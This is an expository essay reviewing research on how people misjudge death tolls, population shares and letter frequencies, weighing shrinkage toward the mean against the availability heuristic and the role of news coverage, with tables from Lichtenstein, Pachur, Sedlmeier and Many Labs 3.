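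The rule also gives the same estimate for any two causes with the same toll, so it cannot explain why the students put homicide above diabetes, which is an example of the secondary bias. Shrinking otherwise accurate estimates brings them closer together but does not change their order, so it cannot explain why most people chose the less frequent cause of death or disease in 199 of 736 comparisons across two studies by Hertwig and colleagues.

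For very rare causes, shrinkage leads people to overestimate. The two groups in Experiment 3 estimated that smallpox killed 88 and 37 Americans a year, when it killed none. If people treat an unprecedented risk the same way, they will overestimate its probability, at least when a researcher asks about it, though they may never think about it unprompted.

Several psychologists had proposed versions of shrinkage before anyone applied it to death tolls. Hertwig and colleagues trace one version to Fiedler and Armbruster, who argued in 1994 that unreliable mental processing pulls frequency estimates towards the average. Unreliability alone would not do this, as the example of the three causes showed, but it would if people filled the gaps in their memories with typical values.

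In the category adjustment model of Huttenlocher, Hedges and Vevea, people blend what they remember about an item with what they know about its category, and rely more on the category when their memory of the item is less exact. A person with no memory of the item would answer with the category's typical value.

Hertwig and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which people know only the average toll for a kind of hazard, such as diseases or accidents. If that were so, nobody could do better than chance in comparing two cancers, yet participants chose correctly in 68 percent of such pairs in one study and 63 percent in another. People evidently know something about particular diseases, so the extreme case is wrong, but the test does not rule out the blended version.

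### Anchors and forms of question

Anchoring looks much like shrinkage, except that the central value comes from the questionnaire instead of from experience. A student in Experiment 3 with an accurate sense of proportion could have reached the same answers from either supplied figure, 50,000 or 1,000 deaths, but the group given the higher figure typically gave estimates about twice as high. If the supplied figure had been the students' only typical value, a weight of 0.45 on their own evidence would have made the higher group's estimates 8.6 times as high (50 to the power 0.55). The actual gap was much smaller, so the students must have drawn their sense of a typical toll mostly from elsewhere.

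The effect was strongest for the causes the students presumably knew least about. For the seven rarest causes that had killed anyone, the car-accident group's estimates were 2.7 to 5.4 times those of the other group. For lung cancer, all cancer and heart disease, the two groups' estimates differed by 20 percent or less. People seem to rely more on a number they are given when they are unsure, as one would expect if shrinkage and anchoring are closely related.

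Anchoring on a supplied figure cannot explain the whole primary bias, because people also underestimated large ratios in the paired comparisons, where the researchers supplied no death toll. In those comparisons, people may have anchored on their first answer instead. Lichtenstein and colleagues cite a 1971 study of word frequency by Carroll, in which people's first estimates correlated at 0.66 with the average of all their estimates.

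Carroll's study also complicates the comparison between words and deaths. He asked people to estimate the frequencies of 60 words directly, including 12 that Lichtenstein and colleagues also used. The slope was 0.58, against 1.03 in Lichtenstein and colleagues' paired comparisons. The estimates had a correlation of 0.92 with actual frequencies, so his participants knew well which words were more common. The amount of flattening a study finds seems to depend on the task as well as on what people know.

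The influenza estimates in *Facts vs. Fears*, which varied widely with the wording of the question, came from an experiment in which 158 people judged how deadly 20 ailments are. Four groups each answered a different but mathematically equivalent version of the question. The table converts their average answers to deaths per 100,000 people with the ailment.

| What people estimated | Influenza | Diabetes | Heart attack |
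|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 100,000 patients | 393 | 487 | 13,011 |
| Total deaths, given the number of patients | 6 | 101 | 3,666 |
| Survivors for each death | 26 | 52 | 131 |
| Total survivors, given the number of deaths | 511 | 5,666 | 27,477 |
| Official statistics | 6 | 800 | 16,250 |

Depending on the version of the question, people overestimated how deadly diabetes is by a factor of seven or underestimated it by a factor of fifteen. A reluctance to write large numbers cannot explain all of this, because the third group's answers correspond to roughly 760 survivors for each death from a heart attack, when the true figure was about five.

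The four groups largely agreed on which ailments were deadlier, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.83. They also tended to underestimate the deadliest ailments and overestimate the mildest, relative to the other answers in their group. This flattening persisted when the question changed, but the overall level of the estimates shifted. A claim that people overestimate some risk in absolute terms may therefore reflect the researcher's choice of question.

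### Misjudged population shares

If shrinkage is a general habit of people who are unsure of a number, it should also appear in judgments unrelated to death. Hertwig and colleagues found that estimates of deaths and disease cases were off by a factor of about three on average, the same as other researchers had found for estimates of countries' populations. Estimates of the size of social groups are a closer test, because researchers have long attributed errors in them to fear of minorities or to news coverage.

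*Bias and ignorance in demographic perception* (Landy, Guay and Marghetis, 2017) reanalysed two surveys. In one, 11,527 people in 14 countries estimated what percentage of the population was, for example, Muslim, Christian, unemployed or over 65. In the other, 38,339 people in 20 European countries estimated the percentage born abroad. Respondents overestimated small groups and underestimated large ones on 95 of the 98 items in the first survey and 19 of the 20 in the second.

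To explain the pattern, Landy and colleagues used the shrinkage rule with log odds instead of logarithms of deaths. The odds of a share are its ratio to the rest, so a 20 percent share has odds of 1 to 4. They assumed that people perceive every share correctly on average and then move their answer towards a typical share. This model reduced the typical gap between predicted and actual answers from 17 percentage points to 6 in the first survey, and from 9 to 5 in the second.

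Adjusting for shrinkage also changed which errors needed a special explanation, and it reversed the direction of the error in 43 of the 98 items. People in all 14 countries overestimated the share of immigrants, in some cases by a factor of eight, but in most countries the estimate was lower than the shrinkage rule predicts for a group of that size. Anyone who attributes the overestimate to fear or news coverage would have to explain why it was not larger.

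A good fit does not show that people shrink their estimates, though. Landy and colleagues fitted the curve to the answers, and they acknowledge that several other models would produce much the same curve. They also used average percentages, which random error can pull toward 50 percent even if nobody shrinks their estimates. Suppose a group makes up 1 percent of the population, and half of people overestimate its odds by a factor of ten while the other half underestimate them by the same factor. Half will say about 9 percent and half about 0.1 percent, for an average of nearly 5 percent. Lichtenstein and colleagues avoided this problem by taking geometric means of death counts.

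Researchers still disagree about whether people overestimate minorities only when asked for a number or earlier, when they observe the people around them. Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025), in *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups*, again attributed the overestimates to shrinkage under uncertainty. Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, replied that people notice and remember rare things more readily, so minorities seem more numerous even before anyone asks for an estimate. Their account resembles availability, since what stands out in memory counts for more than it should.

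People may not need social knowledge to overestimate a small share. Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals from minority groups* that people also overestimate the share of blue marbles among mostly red ones. Judging marbles doesn't require recalling news reports, but the result fits both sides of the later dispute. The few blue marbles might catch the eye, or people might be unsure of the proportion and move their estimates towards the middle.

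Evidence about population shares also applies imperfectly to estimates of deaths. Anyone who overestimates a minority's share must underestimate the rest of the population, because the two add up to 100 percent. Estimates of deaths from different causes don't have to add up to a fixed total. A person could overestimate tornado deaths without underestimating heart disease deaths, so the underestimation of common causes needs its own explanation. Shrinkage can explain it, unlike the greater salience of rare things.

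### Whether shrinkage is a mistake

Shrinking estimates toward the mean biases each one but makes them more accurate overall. The actual death tolls on the 1978 list typically differ from their geometric mean by a factor of about 39. Given that spread, a weight of 0.45 on a student's evidence would be ideal if the evidence were typically off by a factor of about 57. Shrinking would then reduce the typical error to a factor of about 15.

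Landy and colleagues defend ordinary people by pointing out that social scientists also use statistical methods that pull extreme values towards a common one, so it seems unfair to call the same practice ignorance in survey respondents. The defence is sound as far as it goes, but an estimate can be a sensible response to poor information and still be far from the truth. Heart disease killed 369,000 times as many people as botulism. The shrinkage rule gives a ratio of 320 and the students' estimates gave 68, and someone who allocated a health budget using either ratio would spend far too little on heart disease.

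Shrinkage is also sensible only if the typical value is good. Students who took that value from a number printed on the form, which was no guide to death tolls in general, gained less from shrinkage. The two groups in Experiment 3 used different typical values for the same list of causes, so they can't both have chosen the best one.

Combining many people's estimates partly cancels their random errors, so there is less reason for shrinkage in the average, but the shrinkage remains. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggested correcting the primary bias with a regression equation, but this helps only where flattening is the main error. Inverting the equation turns the car-accident group's estimate for stroke into 253,000 deaths, fairly close to the actual 209,100, but it turns their estimate for homicide into 150,000, which is eight times the actual number and further off than the students' own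 figure.

### How to tell shrinkage from availability

According to the availability account, the primary bias arises because people recall about as many deaths from rare causes as from common ones. According to the shrinkage account, people distrust what they know and so move their estimates toward an average. Both accounts predict that estimates will rise too little as actual death counts rise, so another survey of death estimates will not distinguish between them.

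Some of the 1978 results favour shrinkage slightly. In the paired comparisons, the slope was about 0.57 for the students and 0.70 for the better-informed League of Women Voters, which is the direction expected if people give better evidence more weight. But the League members may have been able to recall more deaths from common causes. The effect of the supplied figures is also ambiguous, because someone who recalls three deaths among acquaintances still has to convert them into a national total, and could use a figure on the questionnaire to do so.

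An experiment could separate shrinkage from simple recall by controlling what people know. Participants might read death notices from an invented country and then estimate how many people there die of each cause. Half would be told that the notices are a complete record, and half that they are a small and careless sample, so both groups would have the same notices to recall. Shrinkage would make the line flatter for the group told the sample is unreliable, while simple recall would produce no difference between the groups.

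The experimenter could also make some of the notices vivid without changing their number or how reliable they seem. If availability affects the estimates, people should give higher ones for the causes with vivid notices. With shrinkage alone, vividness should make no difference. Both effects might well appear, since a person can remember a distorted sample and still be cautious about estimating from it.

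## Dramatic deaths, newspapers and public estimates

Students in 1978 thought that homicide killed more Americans than diabetes, when diabetes killed twice as many. Shrinkage cannot explain this error. The usual explanation is that newspapers often report murders and seldom mention diabetes. Daniel Kahneman wrote in 2011 that "estimates of causes of death are warped by media coverage", a remark that Pachur quotes as the common view.

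This view combines three claims: newspapers over-report dramatic deaths, people overestimate how common those deaths are, and the reporting causes people's errors. The evidence for over-reporting is very good. The evidence for overestimation comes mostly from the 1978 study, and hardly anyone has tested whether newspapers are the cause.

### What newspapers report

For Experiment 4, Lichtenstein and colleagues read the *Eugene Register-Guard*, the local daily in the Oregon town where most of their participants lived. They covered every issue from alternate months of 1975, 184 days in all. For each of the 41 causes of death, they counted the deaths reported and measured the space given to them, excluding photographs.

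| Cause | Deaths a year in the US | Deaths reported in 184 days | Square inches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 36 | 154 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 278 | 5,043 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 29 | 357 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 0 | 0 |
| All accidents | 112,750 | 715 | 2,861 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 12 | 131 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 49 | 303 |
| All disease | 1,740,450 | 111 | 727 |

The newspaper never mentioned 19 of the 41 causes, including breast cancer, tuberculosis and cancers of the digestive system. Homicide killed 23 percent fewer people than suicide, but the paper reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides and gave them about 14 times the space. The researchers thought the 36 tornado deaths it reported might have been all those in the country on those days.

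In 1979, Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic compared two newspapers on opposite coasts and found similar biases in their coverage. According to Slovic and colleagues, the papers carried about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. The homicide articles were also more than twice as long.

Hannah Ritchie and two colleagues found the same pattern in Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025), which compared US deaths in 2023 with articles in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. The 15 causes they chose accounted for about three quarters of all deaths. Within this group, heart disease and cancer caused 56 percent of the deaths but received 7 percent of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism received more than half. In the *New York Times*, homicide's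 share of the articles was 43 times its share of the deaths. For terrorism, which killed 16 people in the country that year, the ratio was over 18,000.

The three outlets differed little, despite their different politics. A further check on more than 200 American news sources gave similar shares, according to a methods note by Acisu (2025) that has the same title as the article, *Does the news reflect what we die from?*

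The very large ratios need some care, though, because the researchers counted any article that used the search keywords more than once, whether or not it was about a death. An article on insulin prices counted towards diabetes, and one on terrorism in a foreign conflict counted towards terrorism. The figure of 18,000 therefore compares reporting about terrorism anywhere with deaths from terrorism in the United States. The search terms for homicide included "assault" and "violent crime", so that ratio is probably too high as well. Correcting for this would shrink the ratios but could hardly reverse the ranking, since heart disease and cancer received so little coverage under equally broad search terms.

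Editors have an obvious reason to report this way. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so a headline about it would be the same each day. Nieman Lab (2019), discussing an earlier count in which kidney disease was the most neglected cause of death, asked how much anyone could say about it to an audience that expects news by the minute. According to Our World in Data, a 2025 study by Calvin Isch also found that changes in death rates explain only a tiny part of the changes in coverage.

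### Whether people overestimate dramatic deaths

Pachur tested the contrast between dramatic and quiet deaths on the 1978 data. He also looked for replications that covered at least 20 of the original causes of death and measured both people's estimates and media coverage. To find them, he screened 816 articles that cited the 1978 study and asked researchers in the field for unpublished data through a mailing list.

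Only two studies qualified, and Pachur had co-written both. Hertwig and colleagues studied 45 people in Germany, and Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann studied 85 people in Switzerland. The 74 students from Experiment 3 gave him a third dataset.

Pachur then classified causes of death as dramatic or undramatic, using remarks in the 1978 article and in Combs and Slovic's, such as "sensational", "violent" and "quiet killers". He counted 22 causes as dramatic, including homicide, floods and lung cancer, and 17 as undramatic, including diabetes, stroke and measles. He left suicide and pregnancy out of this classification because he found no suitable remark about either. He also asked 250 Americans to rate how dramatic each cause was on a scale from 1 to 9, and their average ratings correlated at 0.70 with his two categories.

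He ranked the causes by actual deaths, by people's estimates and by media coverage, and put each ranking on a scale from 0 for the lowest cause to 1 for the highest. Among the 41 causes from 1978, diabetes was 33rd from the bottom by actual deaths, a rank of 32/40, or 0.80. The two groups' average estimates, taken together, put it 25th from the bottom, a rank of 0.60, so the students' error for diabetes was −0.20. Pachur also subtracted actual rank from media rank, then checked whether dramatic causes had higher differences than undramatic ones with similar death tolls.

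Across the three datasets, being dramatic raised the media rank of a cause of death by 0.256 relative to its actual rank, or about ten places in a list of 41. It raised the cause's rank in people's estimates by 0.032, or just over one place, with a 95 percent interval from about one place down to nearly four places up.

The table gives Bayes factors for the hypothesis that drama makes a difference against the hypothesis that it makes none. The first figure in each cell comes from Pachur's two categories and the second from the 250 people's ratings.

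| Data | Drama affects coverage | Drama affects estimates |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1978 | 747 / 28,120 | 8.2 / 6.2 |
| Germany, 2005 | 1.9 / 62 | 0.22 / 0.14 |
| Switzerland, 2012 | 15,941 / 19,907 | 0.22 / 0.07 |
| All three | 2,430 / 210,914 | 0.14 / 0.20 |

Newspapers and other media favoured dramatic deaths in all three countries, although the German evidence is weak when judged by category. People also overestimated dramatic deaths in the 1978 data, so Lichtenstein and colleagues described their own results correctly. People did not overestimate them in the German and Swiss data. Taken together, the three datasets are about seven times more probable if drama makes no difference to people's estimates than if it does.

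Even the 1978 result may be somewhat inflated. Pachur relied on remarks by Lichtenstein and colleagues, who made several of them to explain errors they had already seen. Stomach cancer, for example, counts as undramatic, unlike lung cancer, only because they had named it among the underestimated "quiet killers". A classification built partly from the errors will fit those errors better than it should. The ratings by the 250 people do not have this problem and still give a factor of 6.2, so circularity cannot account for the whole effect.

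The choice of ranks matters more because, unlike distance from the 1978 curve, ranks don't measure how large an error is, only whether it changes the order. The students' average estimate for all accidents was already at the top of their list, so it could have been ten times higher without changing its rank. Pachur points out that ranks were sensitive enough to detect the effect in 1978, and that using logarithms would have meant dropping causes with no deaths. Still, people in Germany or Switzerland might have exaggerated dramatic deaths in ways that left the order mostly unchanged.

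Pachur also analysed group averages, because the individual answers from 1978 no longer exist. An average can hide people who overestimate dramatic deaths if others underestimate them. This is less of a worry because he and his co-authors had found similar results for individuals and groups in the German and Swiss studies.

Germans and Swiss may also be poor stand-ins for Americans, because they see different news and tornadoes seldom kill anyone where they live. Pachur's appendix partly addresses this with eight further datasets, mostly from the United States, in each of which between 17 and 462 people estimated deaths from many of the same causes. The researchers had not measured media coverage in these studies. None of the eight datasets gives a Bayes factor above 2 in favour of an effect of drama. The factor is below a third in 10 of the 16 analyses, which Pachur counts as moderate evidence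 that drama has no effect, and the other six analyses are inconclusive.

Pooling all eleven datasets weakens Pachur's case. The overall Bayes factors are 0.40 for the categories and 0.67 for the ratings, both too close to 1 to be conclusive. The estimated effect of the categories is 0.051, or about two places in the ranking, and its interval just includes zero, while the interval for the ratings just excludes it. The results in the appendix are therefore compatible with a small bias towards dramatic deaths, though a bias as large as the media's is very unlikely. The phrase "unbiased minds" in the title of Pachur's article is too strong.

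People can still misjudge particular causes of death without systematically overestimating dramatic ones. The two groups in Experiment 3 made nearly the same errors, and Pachur's reanalysis gives no reason to think those errors were due to chance. His results cast doubt on one description of the secondary bias, that people overestimate the frequency of dramatic deaths and underestimate that of quiet ones.

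### Whether newspapers cause the errors

In Experiment 4, Lichtenstein and colleagues compared the errors from the earlier experiments with eight measures of each cause of death, rather than showing people newspapers and measuring the effect. Two of the measures were the newspaper counts. Four came from 61 new students, who rated how often they had heard of each cause in the media and said whether anyone they knew had died of it or suffered from it. Thirteen employees of a research institute estimated how many people die in a typical fatal episode, and 31 students rated how likely someone with the condition is to die of it.

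The number of deaths reported in the newspaper correlated best with the errors. Its correlations with the residuals of the two groups in Experiment 3 were 0.59 and 0.56, so it accounts for about a third of the variation in the secondary bias. Its correlation with actual deaths was only 0.33. Whether students knew someone who had died of a cause correlated strongly with the estimates themselves (0.90 and 0.88) but only weakly with the residuals (0.19 in both groups).

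The newspaper correlations depend heavily on two causes, all accidents (715 reported deaths) and motor vehicle accidents (298). These were the most reported causes and had the largest positive residuals. They are not independent, since the first includes the second, and the researchers had given one group the figure for motor vehicles. Recalculating from the published figures without these two causes gives correlations of about 0.26 and 0.18. Taking logarithms of the news counts, so that the largest ones weigh less, still gives only about 0.2 for the first group.

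The newspaper count also did not predict errors consistently across tasks. Lichtenstein and colleagues used regressions to find which measures predicted the secondary bias in both groups of a pair. For the direct estimates, these were the number of deaths reported and the number of people killed per episode. For the paired comparisons, they were how often people had heard of the cause, whether they knew someone who had died of it, and how deadly the condition is.

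Two much higher and widely quoted correlations, 0.89 and 0.85, come from Combs and Slovic's study. According to Slovic and colleagues, they are partial correlations between people's estimates and the number of deaths each of the two newspapers reported, holding the true frequency constant. The ordinary correlation between estimates and reported deaths was about 0.70. The partial correlations are easy to misread as measures of how well newspaper coverage matches real deaths.

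A partial correlation is the correlation that remains between two quantities after removing what a third can predict about each. If e stands for people's estimates, n for deaths in the news and t for true deaths, then

partial correlation = (r_en − r_et × r_nt) / √((1 − r_et²)(1 − r_nt²))

where r_en is the correlation between estimates and news, and so on. The result can exceed the ordinary correlation if people's estimates follow the truth closely and news reports do not. Suppose that the estimates have a correlation of 0.90 with true deaths and the news reports one of 0.38. The formula then gives (0.70 − 0.342) / 0.403, or 0.89. Most of the variation in people's estimates comes from real differences between causes, and the newspaper counts closely match what is left over.

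Slovic and colleagues themselves warned that this impressive match could arise in either direction. Newspapers might shape people's beliefs, or editors might print what their readers already find important. Our World in Data likewise says that news organisations respond to what readers want. Murders may also interest everyone, so that editors print them and students remember them from films, gossip or local events. Coverage and estimates would then agree even if the students did not read newspapers.

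The estimates matched both newspapers about equally well, which makes a direct effect of either one harder to believe. They probably came from the Oregon students, and few people in Oregon can have read the east coast paper, though the students may have seen similar stories elsewhere. The similarity between news outlets also makes it hard to test for an effect in the usual way, by comparing readers of different papers, because the papers all report much the same deaths.

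Writers on AI risk have long cited the 1979 study. *Charting deaths reality vs reported*, a post by students on the forum LessWrong, calls it "iconic" and mentions its use in an essay on availability by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. The students repeated the study's comparison of newspaper coverage with deaths using newer data, though other parts of the argument needed new data more.

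Pachur tested whether media coverage predicted people's estimates after controlling for actual deaths and for the number of deaths people could recall among family, friends and acquaintances. Across the three datasets, the Bayes factor for a link between media coverage and estimates was 0.17, moderate evidence that there was none. For recalled deaths, it was about 120 in favour of a link. The recalled deaths were not skewed towards dramatic causes, so relying on them would not have led people to overestimate homicide or tornadoes.

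Media coverage did predict estimates in the 1978 data, but the measure of coverage was doubtful. Pachur's main analysis used students' ratings of how often they had heard of a cause in the media. A student with a vague sense that tornado deaths are common may report having heard of them often for that very reason, so the rating and the estimate would agree because they came from the same impression. Pachur showed that dramatic causes are also over-reported in actual newspaper counts, with Bayes factors between 7 and 82, but this supports only the claim that coverage is skewed, which was not the weak part of the argument.

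Pachur's regressions cannot prove that newspapers have no effect either. They compare about 40 causes of death using averages across people, so they cannot show whether someone who reads more news makes different errors. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to different news reports for some months and asking for their estimates before and after. Without such a study, the case against an effect rests on the absence of a pattern that newspapers should have produced.

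### What this means for availability

The Swiss study is especially hard to reconcile with a simple version of the availability heuristic. It measured media coverage by how many deaths from each cause participants could recall from newspapers, television, the internet, films and novels. Participants recalled disproportionately many dramatic deaths, yet their estimates did not favour dramatic causes.

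Pachur concludes that people discount examples from the media because they suspect that those examples are unrepresentative. This would also explain why Lichtenstein and colleagues' warning to ignore publicity had no effect, since the students might already have been ignoring it. But nobody observed the discounting, and participants may not have thought of newspapers at all when they estimated deaths, remembering the stories only when the researchers asked for them. Both explanations contradict the idea that people simply count whatever examples they have in memory. If people give little weight to deaths they have read about or seen in films, Tversky and Kahneman's suggestion that a film about nuclear war would raise people's estimate of its chances is also less certain.

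All of this is about judged frequency. Pachur says media coverage may still influence how risky people consider something, how concerned they are about it and what they want governments to do. The evidence he cites on perceived riskiness is mixed. A 1986 study found that Americans and Hungarians perceived risks differently, in ways consistent with differences in their news, while a Swedish team that followed people over time in the 1990s found no link between changes in coverage and changes in perceived risk.

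Worry is correlated with exposure to news. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey cited by Our World in Data, 33 percent of American adults who often got local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their family, compared with 10 percent of those who rarely or never got it. The news may have frightened them, but people who already feared crime, or lived where there was more of it, would also have had more reason to follow the reports.

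## The letter-position study behind the availability heuristic

Research on letters has found a gap between what people recall and what they estimate, similar to the gap in the Swiss study of deaths. This matters because a 1973 experiment on letters is the textbook evidence that people judge frequency by what comes easily to mind.

### The experiment and the inference from it

Tversky and Kahneman told 152 people that researchers had counted how often letters appear in the first and third positions of words, leaving out words of fewer than three letters. For each of K, L, N, R and V, the participants chose the position where they thought the letter was more common and estimated the ratio of the two frequencies.

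Of the 152 participants, 105 judged the first position more common for most of the letters, and 47 judged the third more common. The median estimate for each letter was that it appears twice as often in the first position as in the third. In fact, all five letters are more common in the third position, and K is about twice as common there. Tversky and Kahneman found the same bias when each person judged a single letter and when different people judged the two positions. Paying people for accuracy made no difference.

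Tversky and Kahneman attributed the result to how easily words come to mind. Nobody can list every English word with a K in it, so people need a shortcut. Words that start with K are easier to recall than words with K in third place, so people who judge by ease of recall will choose the first position, as most participants did. Because K is more common in third place, an accurate sense of the frequencies cannot explain their choice.

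Tversky and Kahneman did not measure how easily participants thought of words in the letter study. They wrote that it is "certainly easier" to think of words that start with K, which most readers will find plausible, and they inferred from the participants' answers that ease had guided them. Their experiment on naming flowers and Russian novelists did not involve letter positions. The letter study therefore showed that people lean towards the first position, but anything else that produces that lean would explain the answers equally well.

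### Five unusual consonants

The choice of letters suggests one such alternative. Tversky and Kahneman started with the eight consonants that were more common in third place than in first, according to a published word count. They dropped X and Z as rare, and D because it fits the pattern only in three-letter words. The five remaining letters were all more common in third place, so every answer of "first" was wrong.

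In 1991, Lopes and Oden objected that the five letters in the experiment are atypical, since 12 of the 20 English consonants are more common in first place than in third. Someone who knows only that most consonants are more common in first place would sensibly answer "first" every time, and would be wrong about all five letters.

The objection explains the participants' choices better than it explains their ratio estimates. Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998, *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*) found that, counting only first and third places, English consonants as a class appear in first place about 60 percent of the time. That is a ratio of 1.5 to 1, but the participants typically estimated 2 to 1.

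Sedlmeier and colleagues could find only one published replication, a one-page article by White from 1991. White used the original five letters and added F, G, J, M and Q, which are more common in first place. Most people answered correctly for the five new letters and for N, R and V, but wrongly for K and L. People who relied on a general rule about consonants would have answered "first" for all ten. So would people who relied on how easily words came to mind, if words are always easier to find by their first letter.

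### Measuring ease with German letters

Sedlmeier and colleagues measured ease separately from judgment. They used 13 German letters, both vowels and consonants, and asked about the first and second positions instead of the first and third. They chose these positions because people may be unable to ignore very short words when told to. German has no one-letter words, so every word has a second letter and the researchers did not have to exclude any.

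The true shares varied widely by letter. When C is the first or second letter of a German word, it is first 10 percent of the time, because German has many words like *ich* and *schon*. For G, the share is 99 percent.

The researchers measured in two ways how easily students could think of words. In one experiment, 131 students had ten seconds to write down words with a given letter in first or second place. Averaged across the letters, 59.5 percent of their words had the letter in first place. In the other, 20 students said a single word as fast as they could, and the researchers compared the times for the two positions. If a student needed one second for a word starting with R and two seconds for a word with R in second place, R's score for first place was 2/3. These scores averaged 63 percent. Words were easier to find by their first letter, as Tversky and Kahneman had assumed, but the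 ease scores were poor predictors of how common the letters were in each position.

The researchers then compared four accounts of how people judge letters:

- People go by the number of words they can recall.
- People go by the speed with which they recall a word.
- People know only how vowels and consonants behave as classes.
- People keep track of each letter, but their estimates shrink towards 50 percent.

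The last account is the shrinkage rule with a weight of 0.3 on the evidence. The researchers took that weight from a 1953 study by Attneave, in which people's estimates of letter frequencies were about 70 percent closer to the average than the true values were. They shrank the predictions of the other three accounts by the same amount, which gave the two availability accounts their best chance of matching people's estimates. The table shows the resulting predictions for two letters, as the percentage of appearances in first place.

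| Account | C | G |
|---|---|---|
| Number recalled | 50 | 58 |
| Speed of recall | 52 | 59 |
| Letter class | 56 | 56 |
| Shrunken frequency | 38 | 65 |
| True share | 10 | 99 |

The studies mainly tested whether people would recognise that letters such as C are more common in the second position. In Study 1, 114 students in Salzburg judged eight letters each, either all consonants or a mixture of consonants and vowels. In Study 2, 390 students in Munich judged one letter each, because people might use a general rule about consonants only when they see a single letter. In Study 3, another 77 Salzburg students first spent 90 seconds on each of several word-finding tasks, which should have encouraged them to judge by recall.

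The next table shows how well each account predicted the variation in people's estimates from letter to letter. The scores work like correlations, with 0 meaning no match and 1 a perfect match. The letter-class account predicts no differences among consonants, so it has no score for the consonant lists.

| Account | Study 1, mixed | Study 1, consonants | Study 2 | Study 3, mixed | Study 3, consonants |
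|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number recalled | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Speed of recall | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Letter class | 0.48 | – | 0.46 | 0.49 | – |
| Shrunken frequency | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

The shrunken-frequency account did best in every comparison. Its lead over the letter-class account was small for the mixed lists and much larger in Study 2. The students in Study 2 also avoided the mistake from 1973. Four of the consonants (C, R, N and L) are more common in second place, and the typical estimate for first place was not above 50 percent for any of them. The word-finding task in Study 3 moved estimates slightly towards first place without changing the order of the letters.

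These results are strong evidence against the idea that people estimate letter frequencies by sampling words from memory, but they do not rule out every version of it. Students listing words rarely repeated a word, whereas the German word count included every repetition of a common word. Tversky and Kahneman never specified which kind of count should match people's judgments. Sedlmeier and colleagues acknowledged that they could not refute "every possible incarnation" of such a loosely defined concept, and claimed to have refuted only two plausible ones.

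They were less successful at explaining why the 1973 participants had answered so differently. They suggested that those participants might have failed to ignore one- and two-letter words, but they had already noted that few such words contain K, L, N, R or V. They also attributed the difference to the unrepresentative letters. Shrinkage would make people overestimate how often these letters come first, but it only moves estimates towards 50 percent, so it cannot by itself explain the typical 1973 answer of 67 percent.

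### The replication in Many Labs 3

Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016), in *Many Labs 3*, repeated the letter study in English with the original five letters and positions. They tested whether psychological results change over the academic term, using data from students at 20 universities in the United States and Canada and from an online sample.

The results differ by question. When people simply chose the more common position for each letter, 1,612 of 3,088 (52 percent) favoured first place for most of the letters, compared with 69 percent in 1973. Cohen's d, a standard measure of effect size, fell from 0.82 to 0.09. The preference for first place is statistically reliable in so large a group, but it was clear in only about one sample in seven.

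The published statistics for single letters imply that about 59 percent of people chose first place for K and 56 percent for L, while 55 percent correctly chose third place for N. People were evenly split on R and V. White had also found that people were wrong about K and L and right about N.

The estimated ratios seem to show a much stronger effect, with a d of −0.50 among 2,902 people. An online atlas of replications lists Tversky and Kahneman's study as successfully replicated based on this figure alone, and does not mention the result for choices.

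The published description of the ratio question is inconsistent. According to the article, people estimated how many times a letter appears in first place for every ten times it appears in third. Someone who thought first place more common would give a number above ten, which the scoring rule turns into a positive score. Yet the researchers interpret negative scores as favouring first place, and the average score was −0.79. They reversed either the description of the question or the interpretation of the result. The description is more likely to be wrong, because people's choices lean slightly towards first place. In that case, the average score corresponds to a ratio of about 1.8 to 1 in favour of first place, close to the 1973 figure.

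The wording may have inflated the effect. Some people may have answered as if giving a mark out of ten, in which case any answer below ten would have counted as favouring first place. That might explain why people gave such lopsided ratios when their choices were almost evenly split.

### How both results can be true

People may track letter frequencies fairly well and still overestimate how often letters come first in a word. Sedlmeier and colleagues mainly tested whether estimates rise and fall with the true frequencies across many letters, and that pattern would be the same if every estimate were too high by the same amount. Tversky and Kahneman tested the overall level of the estimates for five letters that all have the same correct answer.

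A small lean toward first place can also change people's choices for one letter and not for another. Counting only first and third places, K is in first place about a third of the time, and shrinkage raises people's estimate to 45 percent. If they then add six percentage points for first place, they reach 51 percent and choose the wrong position. German R is in first place about 20 percent of the time. Shrinkage raises the estimate to 41 percent and the same lean raises it to 47, so people still choose correctly.

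A lean of that size would reconcile the German results with the nearly even choices in *Many Labs 3*. The lean could not be much larger in German, since participants put all four consonants that favour second place at or below 50 percent. The 2 to 1 ratio of 1973 would require a lean of about 22 points for K, so the strength of the original result remains unexplained.

It is also unclear whether ease of recall causes the remaining tendency to favor first place. If it did, first place should have a larger recall advantage for K and L than for N, because people were wrong about K and L and right about N. Ebersole and colleagues did not measure this. Researchers could measure it by giving English speakers the word-finding tasks that Sedlmeier and colleagues used in German.

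### Kahneman and Tversky's reply

Kahneman and Tversky defended their research in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996), two years before the German study appeared. They were answering Gigerenzer, who had argued that many errors of judgment disappear when people estimate frequencies instead of the probabilities of single events. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that people often register frequencies "with impressive accuracy", but they pointed out that most of their own early work on availability had concerned frequencies and had found large errors.

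Gigerenzer had also complained that the heuristics were too vaguely defined to test. Kahneman and Tversky answered that representativeness, their term for judging probability by resemblance, needs no prior definition, because one group can rank outcomes by resemblance and another can rank them by probability. An equivalent test in the letter study would have had one group produce words and another judge the letters. When Sedlmeier and colleagues did this in German, the two groups' results did not match.

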